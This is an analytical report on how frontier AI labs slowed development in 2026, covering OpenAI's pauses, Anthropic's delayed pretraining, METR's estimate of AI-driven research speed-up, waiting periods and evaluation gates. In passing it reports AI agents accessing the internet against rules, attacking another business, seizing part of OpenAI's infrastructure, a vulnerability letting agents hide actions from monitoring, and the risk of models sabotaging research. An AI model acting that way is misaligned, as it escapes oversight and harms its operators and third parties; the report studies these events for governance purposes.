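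On 1 October OpenAI resumed RL training and internal inference with its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's count of 11 days, which starts from 20 September, the day of the breach. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause afterwards, so most of its training may have stopped for slightly less than 11 days.

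OpenAI announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, and said that it had barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

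### Anthropic moves its next model to January

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei explained the decision in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei wrote that the delay was not prompted by an incident or by any credible concern that one had occurred.

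Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic itself decides what counts as enough progress, as OpenAI does under its August conditions.

Anthropic has fairly concrete plans for the time. Besides moving staff to safety projects, it has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. Mathur reports that the company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using a significant new algorithm in training, it now assesses how safe the method is and how easily people can monitor the resulting model.

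The postponement covers only pretraining, and smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has separately paused the general release of new advanced models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but that affects customers more than its own researchers. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) also mentions a new 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for capabilities work.

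In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, a user called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic was giving anything up, or had finished pretraining some models and would now spend its time and compute on their later training, as it would have done anyway. The question is reasonable because the latest unreleased model that METR found at Anthropic had finished training only in September or October, so the company had a new model to work on in November with or without a delay.

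Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious and that somebody would blow the whistle. That is a reason to believe Anthropic postponed the run. It is weaker evidence that the delay slowed the company much, because the teams around the run could have worked as fast as before and an employee could still truthfully confirm the new date.

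### What six weeks is worth

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right by that measure, since six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. It is roughly an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over the best Chinese developers.

A six-week delay looks much smaller on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is 1.6 points, or 1.7 if the rate is 15, which is too little to detect in a single model's score. The effect is more striking on METR's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, a lab that would have reached twelve hours by a certain date would be at about nine and a half instead.

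These are upper limits because they assume that all progress at the lab stops for six weeks. Anthropic's limit could be higher. If the near doubling in speed that METR found there meant twice the trend rate, six weeks of progress would be just over three points.

The table applies the 14-point rate to each delay. Its last column shows how much more effective compute a lab could use after waiting that long, under assumptions explained below.

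| Delay | Length | Most it could cost, in index points | Extra effective compute after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 | 6% |
| OpenAI's RL pause in the summer | 14 days | 0.5 | 8% |
| OpenAI's largest RL run | Up to 39 days | 1.5 | 22% |
| Anthropic's pretraining | At least 42 days | 1.6 | 24% |

### How a delayed run catches up

Effective compute is the amount of computation in a training run multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, a lab that adopts it doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

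Suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that the lab's stock of chips grows 2.2-fold. Effective compute then grows 6.6-fold a year. Six weeks is 6/52 of a year, so a run that starts six weeks late can use

(3 × 2.2)^(6/52) ≈ 1.24

times as much effective compute as the original run, or 24% more. The result does not depend much on the exact rates. With algorithms improving 2.5-fold a year, which is the older Epoch estimate that Davidson cited, the gain is 22%. If they improve 3-fold and the lab's processing power quadruples each year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, the gain is 33%.

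The lab can use the extra 24% to train a better model than planned, or to train the planned model faster. A 90-day run would take about 72 days if the lab can use the new chips for it, and would finish about 24 days late instead of 42.

Suppose a lab had planned one large run for November and another for May, but postpones the November run to January and uses the chips and methods it has by then. The lab gets its new model six weeks late, but the model is better than the November one would have been, and the lab has this better model until the May run produces a successor. If the May run starts on time with the same chips and methods as originally planned, the lab ends up with almost the same capabilities it would have had without the delay.

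This assumes that the rest of the lab keeps working. If researchers also stop their experiments, algorithms stop improving and the lab gains only the new chips. Six weeks of waiting then adds about 10% to effective compute instead of 24%, and the May run also lacks the missed algorithmic progress. Small experiments therefore matter more to the long-run effect of a pause than their size suggests. OpenAI's restrictions in July interrupted some of this work, at least for a while. Anthropic's delay lets smaller-scale research continue, although the company's new checks on algorithms could slow their adoption.

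The feedback loop also makes part of a delay permanent. If the new model would have made the lab's research 10% faster, getting it six weeks late loses the lab about four days of research, which using more chips in the next run doesn't recover. The loss grows with the AI speed-up, so a lab whose new model would have doubled the speed of research would lose three weeks from the same delay.

A lab could prevent the catch-up by limiting the run as well as postponing it, for example by promising that the January run will use no more effective compute than the one planned for November. Anthropic's announcement, as reported, moves the date and raises the safety standard but sets no such limit. Without a limit, a longer delay also means a bigger step from one model to the next. Under the same assumptions, a lab that waited a year could do a run with 6.6 times the effective compute. Its safety teams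 would have an extra year, but they would have to prepare for a considerably more capable model.

A six-week delay still gives security engineers time to fix many flaws, as OpenAI's red-teaming in September showed, and those fixes remain in place after training resumes. Progress on alignment is harder to schedule, which is probably why Anthropic left open the possibility of a longer delay.

### Delays after an incident and planned delays

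OpenAI's summer pause is weak evidence of whether the company would slow down when nothing has gone wrong. Its agents had attacked another business and taken control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and even a company with no interest in pacing would have stopped to investigate and repair the damage. OpenAI's actions in the weeks before the pause are better evidence. It had seen forbidden internet access in May and an outage in early July, and it restarted the evaluations after rebuilding one service. OpenAI blames this partly on poor escalation, because the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board.

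In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models over a much less serious incident. The agent had reached a chatbot and asked it for help, but the reported breach had done no damage. This suggests OpenAI had become more willing to stop. The long hold on the largest RL run is also partly a precaution. OpenAI gave the attack and early evidence of Astra's capabilities as separate reasons for slowing down, and Astra had taken no part in the attack.

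Anthropic's delay is better evidence on this point because it is the only one of the three that did not follow an incident at the lab that made it. But outsiders know the original date only from Anthropic, which announced the change on the last day of the month the run was due to start. The decision also came after months of industry incidents and growing public pressure, so it does not show what Anthropic would do without them.

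The timing may also have limited how much ground Anthropic lost. RogerDearnaley, who also commented on StanislavKrym's post, noted that safety problems had recently delayed OpenAI by about as much time. According to OpenAI's dates, its largest RL run lost up to 39 days in the summer and its most capable models lost another 11 in September, for a total of up to about seven weeks. A lab loses little ground by delaying six weeks if its main rival has just lost about as much time. RogerDearnaley sees the delay as consistent with Anthropic's wider strategy of going no faster than it must to keep up with everyone else.

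OpenAI's pauses are better documented than Anthropic's. OpenAI has published the dates of its shutdown and restarts and data on its RL compute, which make it fairly clear that some training stopped and roughly when. Anthropic has given only the months and a minimum length for its delay. January will be a harder test for Anthropic than November was, because it has said it will wait longer if its safety work is not good enough. Delaying the run again while OpenAI trains at full speed would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

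## Keeping the newest models out of AI research

A lab can slow its capability growth without postponing a training run by keeping each new model out of the research that leads to its successor. Anthropic adopted a mild version of this rule in November 2026. How much such a rule slows a lab depends on how much the lab's own models speed up its research, and on how much of that speedup requires the newest model.

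### How a model speeds up research

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether a new mix of training data works better than the old one. Writing and debugging the code takes three days, running the experiment on the lab's chips takes six, and analysing the results takes one. If a model cuts the four days of human work to half a day, the researcher works eight times as fast. But the project only shrinks from ten days to six and a half, which makes it about 1.5 times as fast. The lab gains more if the researcher uses the free days to run other experiments, provided it has chips for them.

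A model can also propose methods. A good proposal may help the lab more than writing code quickly does, because the lab can skip experiments that would have failed. But as of October 2026, people still directed most of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them, not by making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

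The AI speed-up is the factor by which a lab's own models accelerate its research as a whole. It is easy to confuse with the speed-up of one person or task, which is usually much larger, as in the example above.

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" while people supervise. The company put the share at 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, based on ratings by its own models. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The index doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. For a larger speed-up, Claude would have to help with the other 74% too.

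### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence on the size of the speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

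METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive, and some topics were off limits in the interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

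METR first looked for other causes to work out how much of the acceleration came from AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

These figures give a rough estimate of the most that keeping the newest models out of research could slow Anthropic. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the company's pace without that contribution would fall to about 1.2, which is 38% slower. A complete ban on AI would probably slow it somewhat more, since its staff were already using AI in the earlier period.

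Outsiders can check very little of the case for the 80% figure. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the current pace mostly to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report.

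Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reports. Both reasons are plausible, and if the second is right, full disclosure would speed up frontier AI development. But McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and METR acknowledges that the public has to take its word for the most important part of the argument.

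METR said that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

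### How solid is the doubling?

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

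Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, the starting point for the estimate, may have been unusually slow. METR also warns that the index mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check. A model can improve quickly on such tasks without improving as much at open-ended research. The estimate may also be too low, since further automation of research could raise the pace again.

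The released models alone also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate. Adding the newer internal models raises the estimate to 1.9 from about 1.7, the figure Anthropic gave with its Haiku 5.5 model.

Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered other explanations for the jump in the spring of 2026. Anthropic had been behind on the Epoch index and may have caught up. It may also have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it could not keep doing. At the time, Todd did not think a feedback loop had caused the jump. METR's data count against the compute explanation in particular, though outsiders cannot see most of that data.

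Staff report a much larger effect. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity gains are not the same as gains for the whole company. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size, coarse questions and framing of a staff survey the company used.

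Still, Cotra argues that a doubling for the company requires roughly a 12-fold gain for individuals, so the two figures do not necessarily conflict. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and researchers directly speed up only algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year while training compute grows 2.2-fold, algorithms contribute a little under 60% of the growth in effective compute. To double that growth rate with compute growing as before, the lab has to improve its algorithms about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra's own figure is 2.5 to 3.

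Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally (*a* = 0.5 in the research function used earlier) and compute is fixed, labour has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out sooner and raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold.

That is close to the staff's answer, but the agreement is weaker support than it looks because Cotra's estimate depends heavily on the assumed value of *a*. The sevenfold figure would be about fourfold if *a* were 0.3 and 27-fold if it were 0.7.

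Thomas Kwa points out that faster coding can raise code output only so far if the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck, though his analysis of Anthropic's code output is his own opinion and others at METR dispute it. A team that tests twice as many ideas also makes less than twice the progress if the additional ideas are worse.

AI was therefore probably speeding up Anthropic's research substantially by October 2026, but a doubling is a central guess within a wide range. The result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to thezvi.

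### Ways to limit internal use

The simplest limit is to bar the lab from using a new model for capabilities work for a fixed time after training. Anthropic's waiting period lasts 14 days and applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Häggström (2026) quotes the rule in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and says the company may lengthen the wait.

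In the same essay, Amodei proposes that Congress require every frontier lab to wait 60 to 90 days, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The wait Anthropic has adopted is therefore between a sixth and a quarter as long. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, he argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. Anthropic has separately delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

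AI Futures Project suggests a minimum age of perhaps nine months for any model that conducts or assists AI research. The rule is like Anthropic's, but the wait is about 19 times as long. The longer wait matters because a lab may train several models in nine months, so its researchers would always be working with a model several generations old.

A long minimum age would also mean that customers often get a new model before the lab can use it for research, which would give the rest of society time to respond. It would delay the point at which models could sabotage research or align the next model to themselves.

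A lab could instead set a capability ceiling and use only models that score below it on, say, the Epoch index. Unless the lab raises the ceiling, it becomes stricter as the lab's newest models improve. With a minimum age, the permitted models improve too, but later. When the newest models improve by 14 index points a year, a nine-month-old model is about 10 points behind, and if the pace doubles, so does the gap. AI Futures Project considers a ceiling more complicated than a minimum age, presumably because someone has to measure each model first.

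A lab can also limit how widely it uses a model, by giving access to only a few staff or capping the number of agents that run at once. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had restricted internal use of a model built for long tasks. That restriction covered one model, whereas Anthropic's rule applies to every new frontier model. OpenAI's later restrictions on Astra also took a new model out of much of the company's research, but for security reasons and for no fixed period.

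Starting a waiting period "after training" is ambiguous because a lab saves many intermediate versions of a model, called checkpoints, and its staff could use a good one while training continues. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that the lab send an auditor a hash of each checkpoint, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights without revealing them. The lab could use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would initially be ten days and might later grow to 90, since some problems, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, take longer to find.

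Training could continue throughout. The proposal avoids blocking the next checkpoint because labs would then save fewer checkpoints for testing, and because better algorithms would accumulate in the meantime, as they do when a lab postpones a whole run. As an emergency exception, the auditor could release one checkpoint early to deal with an incident.

This proposal is mainly meant to allow time for tests, whereas Amodei presents his as a way to limit speed. A rule that allows time for tests may not slow research. For example, if a lab already tests each new model for two weeks before its researchers get access, a 14-day wait adds no delay.

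### What a wait costs

When a wait does hold a model back, a simple calculation shows by how much it slows research. Let *s* be the speed of research with the newest model, where 1 means no AI help. Let *d* be the speed lost by using the model one generation older, *T* the number of days between new models, and *w* the wait in days. The average share of research speed that the lab loses is

loss = (w / T) × (d / s)

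Suppose a new model arrives every 90 days and raises research speed from 1.8 to 2.0. These numbers are assumptions, chosen to be near METR's estimate. If the lab keeps each new model out of research for the first 14 days, it works at 1.8 instead of 2.0 during that time and loses 14/90 of 10%, or 1.6%, of its research. Over a year, the loss is about six days of research, or 0.2 points at the Epoch index's trend rate, which is too little to notice.

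Under the same assumptions, a 60-day wait reduces research speed by 6.7%, and a 90-day wait reduces it by 10%. A nine-month minimum age, counted as 270 days, keeps researchers three generations behind. If each older generation is 0.2 slower, researchers work at a speed of 1.4 instead of 2, a loss of 30%.

The number of models doesn't by itself change how much a wait slows research. If a lab had a new model every 45 days and each raised research speed by 0.1, a 14-day wait would still slow research by about 1.6%. In effect, the wait keeps the lab's AI help 14 days behind, so the slowdown depends on how much that help improves in 14 days.

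Suppose instead that a new model arrives every 20 days and that each raises research speed by half, with the latest raising it from 4 to 6. The lab then works at two-thirds of its possible speed for 14 of every 20 days and loses 23% of its research progress. The table compares the two cases. In the faster case, each older generation is two-thirds as fast as the next, down to a minimum of 1, the speed of people working without useful AI help.

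| Wait | Loss with a new model every 90 days (1.8 to 2.0) | Loss with a new model every 20 days (4 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.6% | 23% |
| 60 days | 6.7% | 70% |
| 90 days | 10% | 82% |
| 270 days | 30% | 83% |

Anthropic's 14-day rule therefore does very little at the assumed present speed and would do much more in a fast loop. The right-hand column overstates the lasting effect, because a lab whose research slows will take more than 20 days to produce each new model. If each model takes a fixed amount of research, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle from 20 days to nearly 25, so the wait covers a smaller part of it.

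Anthropic may already be between the two columns. The three unreleased models that METR described finished training roughly six weeks apart. If AI help doubled over those three models, as the staff polls suggest, and labour and compute matter equally, each model made research about 12% faster. A 14-day wait would then slow research by 3.6%, and a 60-day wait by about 15%. These are probably high estimates, since METR gives the polls little weight.

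Amodei compares the wait to "a control rod" for the automation loop. Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the chain reaction from running away. The comparison fits in one respect, which is that the wait limits how many successive generations of models, each helping to build the next, a lab can have in a year, however fast its models become. The maximum is 26 with a 14-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and one with a nine-month wait. The lab could still build extra models in between, but it would have to use older ones to do so.

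The 14-day rule is a very loose speed limit because it would still allow a chain of 26 generations a year. Häggström considers the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that reaching a critical capability level takes another six generations of Claude once full recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would delay this by 84 days, but only if research stopped during each wait.

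Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the total effect using AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI progress might accelerate. They calculate that a 14-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because research continues with an older AI model that is only slightly behind. Each delay is still more than twice the length of a single wait, since the lab has to wait again for every new model.

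Their result depends on the model they used, and forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. But it agrees with the simpler calculation that a short wait gains weeks or months. In his first pacing essay, Amodei spoke of gaining "an extra year or two", but in their model neither wait gains nearly that much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks even a year or two would be too little. He writes for AI Futures Project, which believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

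A rule that has little effect now is politically easier to adopt. AI Futures Project points out that people who doubt AI will rapidly accelerate its own development have less reason to object to its version of the rule, because they expect it to restrict little. Similarly, Anthropic gives up almost nothing by promising a 14-day delay today. The promise would become a major sacrifice only if AI began to accelerate its own development faster, which is also when Anthropic would have the strongest reason to drop it.

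### Working around a wait

During the wait, the lab can try to get more work out of the old model. In the research function with *a* at 0.5, a lab needs about 23% more research labour to make up for a 10% loss of speed. If agents do much of the work, the lab can get some of that labour by running more copies of the old model. Labs have plenty of room to vary how much compute they use to run their models. Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do.

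Extra copies of an older model are a poorer substitute for the newest one when the gap between them is large. To get from a speed of 4 back to 6, the lab would need 2.25 times as much labour, and it might have to take chips from experiments to run the additional agents. A limit on the number of agents would stop the lab from compensating this way, which is a reason to combine it with a waiting period.

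A lab could also keep improving the old model and claim that no single update advances the frontier. annawang's version addresses this by comparing every checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so small improvements add up. Anthropic's rule, as Häggström quotes it, does not define what advances the frontier.

Researchers could also save some work for day 15, when the wait ends. In the slow example, the lab lost the equivalent of 1.4 days of full-speed research by using the older model for 14 days. It can recover some of that time if the new model is better mainly at one kind of task, such as finding bugs in large programs, because researchers can do other work first and leave those tasks for the new model.

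A lab can't save all its work for the end of the wait. When the result of one experiment determines the next, a slow first step delays the whole sequence, and chips left idle on day 10 don't add capacity on day 20. Saving up work also gets harder as the loop speeds up. In the fast example, the lab loses the equivalent of 4.7 days per model and has only six days to catch up before the next model arrives and another wait begins. Postponing work therefore weakens the rule mostly when the rule would slow the lab only a little anyway.

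The exemption for safety work is a more serious problem, because it remains just as useful to the lab in a fast loop. For the first 14 days, Anthropic may use a new model to improve its alignment training or its monitoring, and some of that work will also make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety work and what counts as capabilities research. If half of the new model's advantage reached capabilities work this way, the loss would fall from 1.6% to 0.8% in the slow example and from 23% to about 12% in the fast one.

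There is still a good reason for the exemption. It gives safety researchers the best model two weeks before capabilities researchers get it. That head start helps very little in the slow example, but in the fast one safety research could run at 6 while capabilities research ran at 4, provided the teams kept their work separate.

AI Futures Project would also like to exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from its nine-month rule. To enforce the limits of these exemptions, it suggests that a lab do all of its AI-assisted safety research on compute reserved for published work. If the exemptions made the rule too complicated or too easy to game, the group would drop them. Auditors would then have a simpler rule to enforce, but safety researchers would have to study the newest models with help from models at least nine months older.

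## Making scale-ups depend on evaluations

An evaluation gate is a rule that training, internal use or release may not proceed until stated tests or safeguards are in place. A waiting period ends on a fixed day whatever the model can do, but the delay from a gate depends on how the model does. That delay is only the testing time if every model passes at the first attempt, but it could in principle last for years if a model fails and nobody knows how to make it safe.

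### How a gate works

The lab first sets a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which it says it will require stronger safeguards. It then tests whether a new model has reached that level. Test results rarely settle this on their own, so someone at the company has to decide between "yes", "no", and "we cannot rule it out". The last answer matters because a capable model can still fail a test, for example if the testers give it poor instructions or too little compute.

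Once the lab decides that a model has or may have reached the threshold, somebody has to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend anything from approving deployment to requiring stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The advisers cannot block deployment themselves, and anyone who disagrees with the outcome has to appeal to people in the same organisation.

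The last step is to restart, and a lab is better off writing the conditions for this before a hold than during one, when every week is expensive and easy conditions are tempting.

How long a gate delays a lab depends on how much warning the lab gets. If a lab learns 60 days before its next run is due that it needs safeguards that take 90 days to build, the gate delays the run by 30 days. With 90 days' warning, there is no delay. A well-prepared lab can therefore have strict gates and lose no time. Such preparation is good for safety, but it means that gates don't reliably slow a lab down.

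The lab also has to test often enough. If it tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, it will test about every nine months at the 6.6-fold annual growth assumed for delayed runs. At the Epoch index's trend rate, a model could then be ten points past the threshold before anyone checks. Monthly tests would reduce this to just over one point. A lab that tests less often needs to set its threshold lower to leave a margin.

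### Gates on training, internal use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and says the company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

A gate on training slows capability growth most directly, because it delays the next model itself. The lab can later recover part of the delay with newer chips and methods, as it can after any postponed run. A gate on internal use works like a waiting period of unknown length. If a new model would raise research speed from 1.8 to 2.0, the lab loses about three days of research for each month the gate stays shut. A gate on release alone reduces the lab's revenue but hardly slows its research.

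OpenAI's research stage comes before its review for internal deployment. During this stage, the company says, it trains, tests and uses models in sandboxes (closed computing environments). If that use includes experiments on how to build better models, a model can contribute to capabilities work before it has passed the review.

Labs' legal compliance documents focus on release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European requirements, applies to models the company has deployed externally and only in some cases to internal use. Anthropic has a similar document. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that Anthropic's document has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, the legal duties are weakest for internal deployment, where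 required evaluations would slow a lab most.

### What the three frameworks require

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a voluntary framework that goes further than these compliance documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared earlier versions and found that all three set conditions for halting development if safeguards were insufficient. The frameworks have since become less alike.

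The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, and only Critical restricts training. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI may not deploy it without sufficient safeguards. A model at the Critical level could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

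Google DeepMind's framework uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches one, internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. The passage doesn't require training to stop in the meantime. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that are very good at AI research, where AI could speed up its own development.

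Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the clearest promise to stop training, but the company removed the promise in February 2026. The policy now relies on published risk reports and a list of safety goals.

| Framework | What it requires before further training | Who reviews | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sufficient safeguards for any model at the Critical level | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides, board committee oversees | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival has released a similar model |
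| Anthropic | Risk reports and safety goals, with no promise to stop alone | High-risk cases went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust in the 2025 version | Anthropic gave rivals' conduct as its reason for dropping the promise |
| Google DeepMind | A response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold | Internal safety and responsibility councils | Adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar protocols |

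All three companies have allowed for the possibility that their rivals will be less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model at the Critical level if another lab had already released a similar one. Under its framework, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's clause was looser and applied to its protocols generally.

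Such a clause is easy to defend when only one lab has it, because withholding a second dangerous model may protect nobody if one is already on the market. But if several labs have these clauses, the least careful developer can lower the standard for all the others. OpenAI's clause limits this by requiring the company to stay more protective than the rival, so its standard can't fall all the way to the rival's. The clause as Fortune describes it also concerns release, so it doesn't obviously permit OpenAI to train a Critical model without safeguards.

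Another weakness is that the framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" a risk but lets OpenAI decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 text, objects that the sections on safeguards don't say how much assurance is enough, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic had committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Under the rewritten policy, the company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes the new policy's reasoning that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others kept training and deploying without them.

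This is the familiar argument against slowing down alone, and it has some force. A careful lab that stops loses influence over standards, and its best researchers may leave for labs that are still training. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit if the company no longer intends to keep it. Nathan Calvin objects that the new version abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop even when the company can't provide enough assurance about the risk. A pause pledge exists for that situation. Anthropic could also have foreseen the competitive pressure when it made the promise, and a pledge that applies only when a lab has a comfortable lead doesn't restrict it in a close race.

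The safety goals that partly replaced the pledge are more specific but less binding. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method of finding jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) at least as good as the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. It gave itself until January 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of success, and finished in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Outsiders can check whether such a goal was met on time, which they can't do for most safety promises. But no training run had to wait for this goal, and Anthropic can modify a goal before completing it.

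Anthropic later acted more strictly than its policy required. It delayed pretraining until January and set higher safety standards to meet first, which was in effect a gate on training. No pledge required this gate, so the company can remove it without breaking a commitment.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best-documented case of evaluation results delaying development. On 7 August 2026, the company said that, after internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Although it had not confirmed this, it expanded its testing and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

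OpenAI says a model reaches the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and write working exploits for them without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Over the next few weeks, Astra built a chain of exploits against a hardened browser that let a web page run commands on the computer of anyone who opened it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

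The safeguards had to address both the risk that criminals might use the model and the risk that it might attack something on its own initiative. The second risk exists during development as well as after release, so it was the one that mattered for the training gate.

The order of events is a little awkward, because OpenAI restarted its largest RL run, meant for future versions of Astra, on 28 August, four days before it announced Astra's Critical designation. In the same announcement, OpenAI declared the model's safeguards sufficient for release, and customers began to get the model in September. The framework permits this because it requires safeguards but no minimum delay. OpenAI was also cautious in applying the rules as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level, since the safeguards were in force while testers were still gathering evidence.

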